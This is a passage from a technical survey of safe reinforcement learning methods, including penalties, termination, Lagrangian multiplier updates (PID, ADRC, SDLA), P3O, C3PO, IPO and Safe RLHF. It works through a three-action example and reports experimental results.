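Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 against a fixed trade-off between reward and safety, because a designer has no way to work out which penalty will give the desired level of safety, or to check the choice before training. They added that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training. They preferred a separate constraint, which lets the designer directly state how much unsafe behavior is acceptable. They also expected constraints to transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies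 whatever a robot is building.

The three-action example and the *HASARD* results both show that their first objection is hard to answer. The second also applies to many constrained methods. In the humanoid experiment from the first section, three of four constrained methods exceeded the cost limit during training. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that a designer can misspecify a cost function, just as they can a reward function.

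The main argument for fixed penalties is simplicity. A designer can add one by changing a single line of code, and PPO needs no second value network to predict cost. On two of the *HASARD* tasks, an arbitrary penalty of 1 also gave the highest reward of any method that met the cost limit.

Some researchers keep the penalty weight fixed but apply it only to cost above the limit. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) uses a theorem that a large enough fixed weight gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. The algorithm then doesn't need a multiplier, which is a penalty weight it adjusts during training. In the three-action example with a limit of 0.5, the optimal policy chooses B half the time for any weight above 20 on the excess. If that weight applied to every catastrophe instead, the optimal policy would never choose B.

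*SafeRL-Kit* applies the idea to an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse old data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies it to PPO training of language models, with a penalty that takes effect only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. Both methods still train a second network to predict cost. *CSPO* (2026) warns that the theorem holds only for certain penalty functions. It adds that such methods often need large penalty weights, which can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious.

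### Ending the episode at a catastrophe

A designer can also end the episode as soon as a catastrophe happens, so that the agent loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) recommends this as the most direct way to handle constraints, because the agent does not have to learn what to do after a violation.

Ending the episode after a catastrophe deters the agent only through the future reward it would lose. If a catastrophe ended the episode in the three-action example, always choosing B would earn 19.5 on average, compared with 10 for A. The agent would still learn to choose B, and 65% of its episodes would end in catastrophe. In a 100-step episode, an agent that could observe the time remaining would do best to choose A for 89 steps and then B for the last 11, when it has less future reward to lose.

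Negative rewards can even make a catastrophe attractive. Suppose every reward in the example were 4 lower, so that A gives −3, B gives −1 and C gives −4. In episodes of fixed length, this would not change which policy is best. But if a catastrophe ends the episode, choosing C immediately gives a total reward of −4, while choosing A ten times gives −30.

*Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) gives a rule for the terminal penalty, an extra penalty applied when the episode ends. If all other rewards are positive, a penalty of zero is enough to make ending the episode the worst outcome. If they are negative, the penalty must outweigh the losses the agent avoids by stopping. For example, if the worst reward is −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted future return can be no worse than −100, so any penalty above 100 makes stopping worse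 than continuing.

Making termination the worst outcome does not guarantee the right balance between risk and reward. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) illustrates this with three paths across a grid. Each step gives a reward of −1, and some squares may end the episode in an unsafe state. All three paths satisfy the safety constraint, and the designer wants the middle one.

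| Terminal penalty | Return: riskiest path | Middle path | Safest path | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.8 | −8 | Riskiest |
| 10 | −11.75 | −4.8 | −8 | Middle |
| 100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | −8 | Safest |

By these figures, the middle path is best when the terminal penalty is between about 1 and 42. To find that range, the designer has to know each path's risk and length, and so must already know which path is best.

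Van Havermaet and colleagues ran their learning experiments with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a constrained version of TRPO, rather than PPO. In one navigation task with a terminal penalty of zero, CPO learned to seek out danger. In another, with a penalty of 5,000, it avoided all risk and took needlessly long routes. Their modified version removes the terminal penalty from the advantage estimates and relies on the constraint for safety.

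Experiments with PPO show similar problems. *CaRL* (2025) reports that PPO planners with terminal penalties drove aggressively to make quick progress until the designers added a constant survival bonus. In a stricter version of the *HASARD* tasks, a violation ends the episode or removes most of the agent's progress. PPO with a fixed penalty became so cautious in this version that it scored 0.47 in Collateral Damage, compared with 10.12 for PPO without the penalty. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of a robot arm, let episodes continue after collisions because, when collisions ended episodes, an agent without extra guidance had collided in every one.

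*CaT* (2024) is a method for training legged robots with PPO. Ending the episode at every violation prevents the robot from learning how to recover, so *CaT* sets a probability of termination that rises with the size of the violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a problem with this approach. The termination probability scales down penalties as well as rewards, so a robot can reduce its penalty for other unwanted behaviour by violating a constraint. At a termination probability of 0.5, a penalty of 2 counts as 1. The study replaces the penalties with rewards for good behaviour, so that no part of the reward is negative.

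### Penalties from a learned danger predictor

A penalty can also come earlier, when the agent enters a state that often leads to a catastrophe. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) used a deep Q-network (DQN) instead of PPO. A DQN learns the value of each action from stored experience. They trained a second network to estimate F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, and subtracted λF(s′) from the DQN's training target. Here s′ is the next state, and λ, the "fear factor", sets the size of the penalty.

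Lipton and colleagues were mainly concerned with forgetting, which also affects PPO. Once examples of catastrophes become rare in a DQN's stored data, its policy can drift back towards dangerous states. A larger penalty doesn't help after the examples are gone. They store dangerous and safe states separately and train the predictor on equal numbers of each. This could also help PPO, but a penalty learned from experience cannot prevent the first catastrophes.

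The predictor also has to look far enough ahead. In a pole-balancing task, a predictor that looked only a few steps ahead sometimes detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so the experiment used 20 steps instead. Intrinsic fear raised the reward on the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. It also reduced catastrophes on Asteroids, but their rate stayed about the same on Seaquest.

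Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward lost by adding the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, the average reward falls by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.005 per step. This limit is useful when the best policy rarely enters dangerous states, but it is too loose to help much when the highest rewards come from taking risks, as with B in the three-action example.

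In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues combined PPO with a learned fear penalty. They trained the penalty's predictor in advance on 38 dangerous and 38 safe examples, so the agent did not have to experience the danger first. The task was a simulated walk of up to 150 steps, in which a fatal mistake ended the episode without a negative reward. They varied how certain the predictor had to be before the penalty applied.

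Plain PPO survived for 115 steps on average. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60, the agent survived for 129 and 135 steps, but with a threshold of 0.95 it survived for only 108. None of these agents learned the task, and their average task reward was close to zero. An earlier fear penalty, which was always at least slightly negative, cut survival to 61 steps. Each extra step lowered the agent's total reward, so dying early became the best option.

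## Penalties that adjust during training

A fixed penalty works well only if the designer finds the right size before training. PPO-Lagrangian instead adjusts the penalty weight, or multiplier, during training. The designer sets a cost limit, and the multiplier rises when the measured cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Ray and colleagues combined PPO with this older method in 2019 for Safety Gym, their set of simulated robot tasks, and many later studies use the result as a baseline.

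The name comes from Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. The method rewrites the CMDP as

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ is the multiplier (unrelated to the λ in advantage estimation). If a policy is over the limit, raising λ lowers this value without end, so that policy cannot be the maximum. If a policy is within the limit, the lowest value comes at λ = 0, which leaves only the return R(π). The solution is therefore the best policy that respects the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price for violating the constraint.

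### One round of training

Each round begins as in ordinary PPO, with the current policy collecting a batch. The program records each step's cost alongside its reward and computes the average cost per episode, Ĉ.

PPO-Lagrangian estimates two advantages for each action, using one value network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. A single network could predict reward minus λ times cost, but its predictions would be out of date whenever λ changed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use separate networks for this reason.

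The algorithm combines the reward advantage Â_R and the cost advantage Â_C into one number:

Â = (Â_R − λÂ_C) / (1 + λ)

An action with a positive cost advantage leads to more cost than the policy's average, so subtracting the cost advantage makes that action less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from causing huge updates. For example, with λ = 4, reward has a weight of 20% and cost has a weight of 80%.

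PPO uses Â in its clipped objective and makes its usual passes over the batch. Finally, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

where η is the step size. Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier before the policy, so that each policy update uses the latest cost measurement.

In the three-action example, a limit of 0.5 catastrophes per episode is 0.05 per choice. These are the combined advantages for a policy that chooses uniformly:

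| Multiplier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | +1.67 | −1.33 |
| 3.2 | +0.20 | +0.60 | −0.80 |
| 20 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| 40 | +0.35 | +0.30 | −0.65 |

A and B break even at λ = 20, as with a fixed penalty, but PPO-Lagrangian has to learn this value during training. The best policy within the limit is still an even mix of A and B, with an average reward of 2 per choice.

Some implementations normalise the reward and cost advantages separately before combining them. This changes the break-even multiplier by an amount that depends on the current policy. In the example, the break-even multiplier would be about 7.7 for a uniform policy and about 4.4 for an even mix of A and B, so the algorithm would have to track a value that shifts as the policy changes.

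### The delay before the multiplier takes effect

Suppose λ starts at 0 and the step size is 10. The uniform policy causes 0.367 catastrophes per choice, so the first batch raises the multiplier to

10 × (0.367 − 0.05) ≈ 3.2

B is still the best action at this multiplier value. If the agent now always picks B, its cost is 0.1 per choice and the multiplier rises by 10 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.5 per update, so it takes 34 more updates for the multiplier to pass 20. With 2,048 steps per batch, the agent causes about 7,000 catastrophes during those updates, on top of about 750 in the first batch.

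The step size has a large effect on the delay:

| Step size | Multiplier after first batch | Further updates to pass 20 | Catastrophes in those updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 394 | about 81,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 34 | about 7,000 |
| 100 | 31.7 | 0 | 0 |

A step size of 100 looks best here, but it moves the multiplier by 5 in every update where the agent picks only A or only B, so the multiplier overshoots 20 by more than it would with smaller steps. Small steps also have theoretical support. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for this kind of method require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, although this can allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

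The scale of the rewards also affects how long the agent keeps choosing B. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the break-even multiplier would be 200. With a step size of 10, the agent would choose B for about 394 updates instead of 34.

### Why the cost oscillates

Even at 20, the multiplier does not make the agent settle on an even mix of A and B. As with a fixed penalty, no single value does, because the agent prefers B below 20 and A above 20. If the agent could switch instantly, it would alternate between always choosing B and always choosing A as the multiplier moved between about 19.7 and 20.2. Catastrophes would average out to the limit over time, but every second policy would cause twice as many as the limit allows.

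An entropy bonus smooths the switch, but only slightly at common settings. With a coefficient of 0.01, the best policy goes from choosing B 90% of the time to 10% as the multiplier rises from 19.8 to 20.2.

In practice PPO changes the policy gradually, which makes the swings larger. Suppose A's probability has fallen to 1% by the time the multiplier passes 20, and each update then raises that probability by a fifth. A needs 22 updates to reach 50%. The cost stays over the limit throughout, so the multiplier climbs to about 28. The policy now has the right mix, but the penalty is much too large and keeps pushing the policy towards A. The multiplier needs at least 17 more updates to fall back to 20, and the agent earns less reward than it could in the meantime. Once the multiplier drops below 20, the same delay occurs in the other direction.

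The multiplier peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. Stooke and colleagues saw this pattern in simulated robots and identified it as a familiar problem from control engineering. The standard update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. A heater that gains power for as long as a room is too cold has the same problem, because its power is highest when the room reaches the right temperature.

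### PID control

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which engineers use widely in machines and industrial plants. It sets the multiplier to

λ = max(0, K_P(Ĉ − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_prev))

where I is the running total of Ĉ − d, kept at or above zero, and Ĉ_prev is the cost of the previous batch. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula gives the standard update.

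The proportional term responds to the current excess. In the three-action example with K_I = 10 and K_P = 100, it adds 5 to the multiplier while the agent always picks B, and less as A becomes more common. If A again gains a fifth per update, the multiplier starts to fall once A's probability passes about 19%, rather than 50%. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is increasing, even if it is still within the limit.

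Stooke and colleagues tested PID control with PPO in Safety Gym. On a task where a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons, costs oscillated under the standard update at limits from 50 to 200, and proportional control damped the oscillations. They also varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting. Adding proportional control reduced the total violation during training wherever K_I was below 0.1. Without proportional control, a large K_I also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In a separate test, the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit.

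They also addressed the problem of reward scale by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. On a simple navigation task, this made training almost identical whether rewards were normal, ten times smaller or ten times larger.

PID control had mixed results in later comparisons. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and standard updates, even after considerable tuning, although it used TRPO instead of PPO. In *CSPO*'s 2026 experiments, with five seeds per task, PPO with PID updates earned a return of 2,798 on the running task HalfCheetah, compared with 1,841 with standard updates. On the navigation task PointGoal, it earned only 6.4, compared with 21.8. Controller gains that suit one task can evidently work poorly on another.

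### Active disturbance rejection control

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to reduce this dependence on tuning. The cost changes during training for many reasons besides the multiplier, such as new policy behaviour and random noise. ADRC treats these as a single disturbance, estimates its size from recent costs and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it.

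ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. When the cost is steady at the start, the target after time t is

d + (C₀ − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

where C₀ is the initial cost and k sets the speed. This avoids the sudden jump in the multiplier that can cause overshoot, but it deliberately tolerates violations early in training. In the three-action example, with k = 0.1 and one unit of time per update, the target stays above 0.1 catastrophes per choice for about 33 updates. An agent that always chose B would be below the target for that whole period.

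Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of updating the multiplier in PPO, with five seeds per task. In CarPush, a simulated car pushes a box to a goal, and in RacecarGoal, a simulated racing car drives to a goal.

| Task | Update | Share of training over the limit | Average cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | Standard | 68% | 43.4 |
| CarPush | PID | 62% | 33.7 |
| CarPush | ADRC | 42% | 29.2 |
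| RacecarGoal | Standard | 81% | 54.2 |
| RacecarGoal | PID | 72% | 49.0 |
| RacecarGoal | ADRC | 47% | 30.1 |

ADRC had the lowest average on every measure, but it still spent more than 40% of training over the limit. The results also varied widely between seeds. On RacecarGoal, the standard deviation of the violation rate was about 20 percentage points or more for all three methods. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, finished policies violated the limit 14% of the time with ADRC and 28% with PID, and earned almost the same reward.

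Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound for one of ADRC's settings, which the program can estimate during training. The other settings still affect the violation rate. In separate PPO tests on RacecarGoal, the rate ranged from 33% to 63% across different target speeds, and from 20% to 70% across different values of one control gain. All of these rates were below PID's 79%. Much of the improvement depends on the moving target, since removing it raised the rate from 33% to 65%.

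### Extra penalties during a violation

Another way to reduce the delay is to add a penalty that takes effect immediately when the cost exceeds the limit and vanishes when the policy is safe again. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, do this with an augmented Lagrangian, which includes the square of the excess:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (β/2) × max(0, C(π) − d)²

While the policy is over the limit, each extra unit of cost adds a penalty of λ + β(C(π) − d). This per-unit penalty grows with the violation, even before λ rises.

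The squared term gives the agent in the three-action example a reason to mix its actions. With λ = 15 and β = 200, the best policy picks B 75% of the time. Its cost is 0.025 over the limit per choice, which makes the total penalty 15 + 200 × 0.025 = 20. As λ rises from 15 to 20, the best share of B falls from 75% to 50%. λ also rises more slowly as it approaches 20, because the excess cost shrinks. If λ passes 20, the squared term no longer helps, and the best policy is again to pick A every time.

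Ding and colleagues prove that a finite β is enough to make the solutions match those of the original constrained problem if λ is close to its best value. In their main experiments, they used a much milder penalty, setting β equal to the multiplier's step size. When they made β more than 20 times larger in one task, some policies broke the limits. They suggest that a very large squared penalty amplifies estimation errors and causes its own oscillations.

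A second version of PPO-EAL adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to each multiplier update, which Ding and colleagues call momentum. Because the changes accumulate in the multiplier, this term works much like the proportional term in PID control.

Both versions were tested on four simulated tasks: balancing one pole on a cart, balancing two, reaching with a robot arm and walking on four legs. The walking robot had limits on how often its joint positions, joint speeds and torques could exceed set thresholds. The table shows the violation rates late in training.

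| Method | Position | Speed | Torque | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% | – |
| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.1 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.5 |
| PPO-EAL with momentum | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian also met all three limits, and PPO-EAL earned only about 2% more reward. The difference was much larger on the arm task, where PPO-EAL with momentum scored 33.7 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 18.7. But plain PPO scored only 18.5 there, so the safety constraints probably did not cause PPO-Lagrangian's low score.

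When Ding and colleagues repeated the walking task with five seeds, several runs without momentum exceeded the torque limit. With momentum, the average over the five runs met every limit. The team also trained a gear-assembly policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot without further training. On the robot, the policy improved the success rate and reduced peak contact forces.

*CSPO* uses a similar squared penalty but scales it by how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. It adds this amount to the multiplier during a violation:

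α × excess cost / (size of the cost gradient)²

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation to remove in one step. Suppose the cost is 10 over the limit and α = 0.3. If the cost gradient has size 5, the extra multiplier is 0.12. If it has size 50, a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost, so the extra multiplier is only 0.0012. Without this scaling, a correction strong enough for the first case could overshoot badly in the second.

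The experiments compared *CSPO* with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, using five seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. On all four navigation tasks, *CSPO* had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. On PointGoal, its return was 23.8 and its cost was 23.7. On HalfCheetah, its return of 2,008 was lower than that of several other methods that met the limit, including PID.

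*CSPO* also measures how long a policy takes to get back within the limit. On the walking task Ant, recovery averaged 3.6 epochs (rounds of training) where the cost gradient was small and 5.3 where it was large. On a humanoid task, the figures were 2.3 and 6.2. The slower recovery is intentional, since *CSPO* makes smaller corrections where the cost is more sensitive. Its measure of how often violations occur leaves out the first 30% of training, so it covers little of the period when an untrained agent is likely to do the most harm.

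### Recomputing the multiplier from each batch

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces gradual updates with a new multiplier calculated from each batch. The obvious method, minimising λ(d − C) for a fixed policy, does not work. It sets the multiplier to zero whenever the cost C is under the limit d, and to the largest allowed value whenever C is over it. Even with perfect cost measurements, the penalty would be either off or at full strength, which engineers call bang-bang control.

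The method, called SDLA, replaces this switch with a smooth response:

λ = β(Ĉ + C_w − d)

The result stays between zero and a maximum. C_w is a weighted average of the batch's episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. Because C_w depends on λ, the program finds the result with a short numerical search.

With this formula, the penalty can start before the average cost reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, β is 0.1 and every episode in a batch has the same cost, so Ĉ and C_w are equal. The multiplier is 0 at a cost of 10, 1.5 at 20 and 2.5 at 25. If the episodes that earn the most reward are also the most dangerous, C_w is higher and the penalty starts sooner.

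On OmniSafe, a standard library of safe learning methods and tasks, SDLA exceeded the cost limit less often during training than PPO-Lagrangian. With a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, the share of logged updates over the limit fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7% with SDLA on Ant, and from 41.7% to 13.0% on the two-legged Walker2d. Final rewards on Ant were almost equal, at 3,200 for SDLA and 3,206 for PPO-Lagrangian. SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update, so the reduction in violations came from better-timed changes rather than smaller ones.

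An early start to the penalty does not fully explain the result. A variant with the same starting point for constant costs, but without SDLA's adjustment for the current average cost, exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. On Swimmer, it exceeded the limit in 74.1% of updates, compared with 27.1% for SDLA.

On the *HASARD* video-game tasks, SDLA met the average cost limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty, and in each one it had the highest reward of any method that met the limit. In the easiest version of Armament Burden, where the cost limit was 50, SDLA scored 19.5 with a cost of 12.8, while PPO with PID control scored 9.0 with a cost of 49.8. SDLA also scored higher than human players in six combinations, although the human figures come from only ten episodes each. The baseline results came from earlier runs, and their published learning curves use three runs per method,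 compared with five for SDLA.

Unlike the standard update, SDLA can stop raising the penalty while a violation remains, and its theory limits the size of that violation. To guarantee exactly the best policy, the designer would have to set β using the best multiplier, which is the unknown that the method is meant to find. The experiments capped the multiplier at 10, but the agent in the three-action example would keep choosing B at any value below 20, so the designer would have to raise the cap or rescale the rewards.

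### What an adjusting penalty cannot do

All of these methods learn about danger from costs the agent has already incurred. No multiplier, however large at the start, can prevent the roughly 750 catastrophes in the first batch of the three-action example, because the policy has not yet learned which actions are dangerous. Ray and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of methods like PPO that have no model of the environment and do not store old experience, since they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

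*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) compared its own method with PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods on a navigation task. The other three entered hazards while learning, but the study's method never took an unsafe action. It divided the area into a 50 × 50 grid and used measured distances to hazards to judge whether a move was safe before making it, which is hard to do in more complex environments.

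The delay is much longer when catastrophes are rare. Suppose B caused a catastrophe once in 10,000 choices and the limit were half that rate. The break-even multiplier would be 20,000. With a step size of 10, the multiplier would rise by an average of only 0.0005 per update while the agent kept choosing B, so it would take about 40 million updates to break even. A much larger step size would shorten the wait, but the multiplier would still fall after the roughly four in five batches that contained no catastrophe, and a single catastrophe would raise it sharply.

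With a cost limit of zero, the standard update can raise the multiplier but never lower it, because the measured cost cannot be below zero. The agent may become increasingly cautious, but the multiplier rises only after a new violation.

The methods also control average cost, which can hide very bad episodes. *Saute RL* reports that on CarGoal, a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, TRPO with PID control had an average cost per episode of 13.7, but 10% of episodes had a cost of at least 48 and 1% had a cost of at least 83. The standard update had a higher average, 16.7, but a lower threshold for its worst 1% of episodes, 64.

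One response is to give each state its own multiplier, so that safety in one state cannot make up for danger in another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. The paper warns that such a network makes oscillation worse, partly because it can penalise safe states near hazards. Its method adds a squared penalty to stabilise training.

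### Language models

Dai and colleagues applied the same scheme to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's preferences between responses. *Safe RLHF* collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, and uses PPO with a multiplier to maximise helpfulness while keeping the expected cost under a limit. *BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to the model Alpaca-7B and found lower costs on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Later work addresses some of the same weaknesses that the scheme has in robotics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test that gives a formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, which *Safe RLHF* lacks.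 *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates so that the final policy converges, rather than only the average over training. Researchers have also moved the scheme from PPO to GRPO, where normalisation creates a new problem. If the responses to a prompt differ only in cost, dividing by their spread cancels the multiplier. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow language instructions, avoids this by normalising reward and cost separately. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies the same problem in models that handle images and text, and also shows that if the cost model is biased, the multiplier responds to the bias instead of the real level of harm. Correcting both problems reduced the rate of harmful responses on unseen prompts from 8.9% with standard GRPO to 4.8%.

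## Penalties and barriers inside the PPO objective

PPO-Lagrangian has to learn its multiplier, and the agent can cause thousands of catastrophes while the multiplier rises. Several other designs put the cost limit into PPO's objective and penalise the policy according to how its estimated cost compares with the limit. The designer chooses the shape and strength of the penalty in advance, so there is no multiplier to learn.

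### A penalty that starts at the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced P3O. It keeps PPO's clipped reward objective and adds a clipped estimate of the new policy's excess cost:

L_cost = average of max( ρₜÂ_C , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_C ) + (1 − γ)(C(π_old) − d)

Here Â_C is the cost advantage, as in PPO-Lagrangian. The last term is the old policy's excess over the limit, and the factor 1 − γ converts it from a discounted total to a per-step figure. The average predicts how much the new policy will raise or lower that excess.

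PPO's reward term takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values to avoid overstating a gain in reward, while the cost term takes the larger to avoid overstating a fall in cost. If an action has a cost advantage of +0.5 and its ratio has already dropped to 0.7, the unclipped value is 0.35 and the clipped value is 0.40. The cost term takes 0.40, and its gradient is zero. The clip therefore slows the policy's move away from a dangerous action, as it does in ordinary PPO.

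P3O maximises

L_clip − κ × max(0, L_cost)

where κ is a penalty factor. The function max(0, x) is a hinge: it is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. While the policy is within the limit, the penalty is zero and P3O behaves like ordinary PPO. Above the limit, each unit of excess cost reduces the objective by κ. Ding and colleagues use a similar clipped cost estimate in PPO-EAL, but combine it with a learned multiplier.

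Suppose the agent in the three-action example has stopped choosing C and picks B with probability q. Its average reward per choice is 1 + 2q, its cost is 0.1q and the limit is 0.05, so P3O's objective is

1 + 2q − κ × max(0, 0.1q − 0.05)

The table compares three values of κ with a fixed penalty of 20 on every catastrophe.

| Share of B | κ = 15 | κ = 20 | κ = 25 | Fixed penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
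| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

With κ = 25, the best policy picks B half the time, which puts it exactly at the limit. With κ = 15, the penalty is too weak, so the best policy always picks B and exceeds the limit.

A fixed penalty cannot produce the mixed policy because the reward and the penalty are both linear in q. Their difference is therefore also linear, so it is highest at one end or, with a penalty of 20, flat. The hinge changes the slope at the limit. With κ = 25, the objective rises at a rate of 2 below the limit and falls at a rate of 0.5 above it, so it peaks at the limit.

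### How large the factor has to be

Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite penalty factor κ is enough to give the penalised problem the same solutions as the constrained problem, provided κ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. With several constraints, κ has to be at least as large as the largest multiplier. In the three-action example, the multiplier is the break-even value of 20.

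The proof uses this multiplier, λ*. The penalized objective for a policy over the limit is its reward minus κ times the excess. If κ is larger than λ*, this value is less than the policy's reward minus λ* times the excess, which is no more than the best reward available within the limit. A policy that breaks the limit therefore cannot maximize the penalized objective.

The table shows a small gap in the theorem. At κ = 20, every share of B from 0.5 to 1 has the same score, so most of the solutions break the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves a version that requires κ to be strictly larger than the multiplier. It also assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the quantities being optimised, and that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The three-action example meets these conditions, but the reward and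 cost generally don't have these shapes as functions of a neural network's parameters. If the cost limit is zero, no policy can have a cost below it, because cost cannot be negative.

Because the designer does not know the multiplier in advance, one version of P3O raises κ repeatedly during each update, up to a maximum. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead normalised the reward and cost advantages separately and used κ = 20 throughout. In the three-action example, this normalisation lowers the break-even value near the limit from 20 to about 4.4, so κ = 20 is more than enough. But if B caused a catastrophe once in 10,000 choices and the limit were half that rate, the break-even value would be about 141 even after normalisation, and an agent trained with κ = 20 would learn to choose B every time.

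A factor just above the threshold also brings the policy back slowly. In the example with κ = 25, an agent taking small gradient steps approaches the limit from below four times as fast as it returns from above, so it spends about 80% of its steps slightly over the limit. With κ = 100, that share drops to 20%, but each correction is larger and estimation errors in the cost have more effect.

### P3O's results

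Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three constrained methods, using five seeds per task. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle but must stay inside a narrow strip. In PointGather, a simple robot collects apples and avoids bombs. FOCOPS, one of the baselines, computes an ideal constrained update and then fits the policy network to it.

| Method | AntCircle: reward / cost | PointGather: reward / cost |
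|---|---|---|
| Limit | – / 50 | – / 0.5 |
| P3O | 253.9 / 46.2 | 4.57 / 0.51 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 / 34.5 | 3.14 / 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 / 27.7 | 3.49 / 0.48 |
| CPO | 214.5 / 57.7 | 3.11 / 0.73 |

P3O earned the highest reward on both tasks. On AntCircle, it also used more of the allowed cost than FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian did, which the hinge encourages. PointGather subtracts 1 from the reward for each bomb, so every method on that task had a fixed penalty as well as a constraint.

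In a navigation task with separate limits for two kinds of obstacle, an agent trained with P3O began over one limit and finished within both. When Zhang and colleagues applied only one of the limits, the agent stayed within that limit but exceeded the other. The section on comparisons covers P3O's reward and violations in CRAX.

### Approaching the limit gradually

P3O lets the policy use its whole remaining cost allowance in a single update. Milosevic and colleagues argue that reaching the limit too early can trap a policy in a poor solution, and propose a modified version, C3PO, in which the policy approaches the limit in stages. When the policy is below the limit, the penalty starts once an update would use more than a fraction w of the remaining allowance. Setting w = 1 gives P3O.

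The C3PO experiments used w = 0.05. If the agent in the three-action example starts by always choosing A and uses the full 5% of the remaining allowance at each update, it takes 14 updates to use half the allowance and 45 to use 90% of it. If the policy is already over the limit, C3PO applies the same penalty as P3O.

C3PO finished within the cost limit of 25 on six of eight simulated tasks, each run with five seeds. Its final cost was 37.9 on PointGoal and 53.4 on CarButton, where a car has to press the right buttons. C3PO's penalty also allows unsafe policies during training.

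They also tested P2BPO, which replaces the hinge with a smooth curve. Its final costs were so high that they left it out of their summary chart, and they suggest the costs may be high because P2BPO lacks a penalty factor. This fits the exactness theorem, since a penalty with a slope of 1 is too weak whenever the multiplier exceeds 1.

### A barrier below the limit

A barrier penalises the policy before it reaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithm to PPO's clipped objective:

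L_clip + (1/t) × log(d − C(π))

The sharpness t sets how closely the barrier approximates a hard constraint. As the cost approaches the limit d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no finite reward can make up for reaching d.

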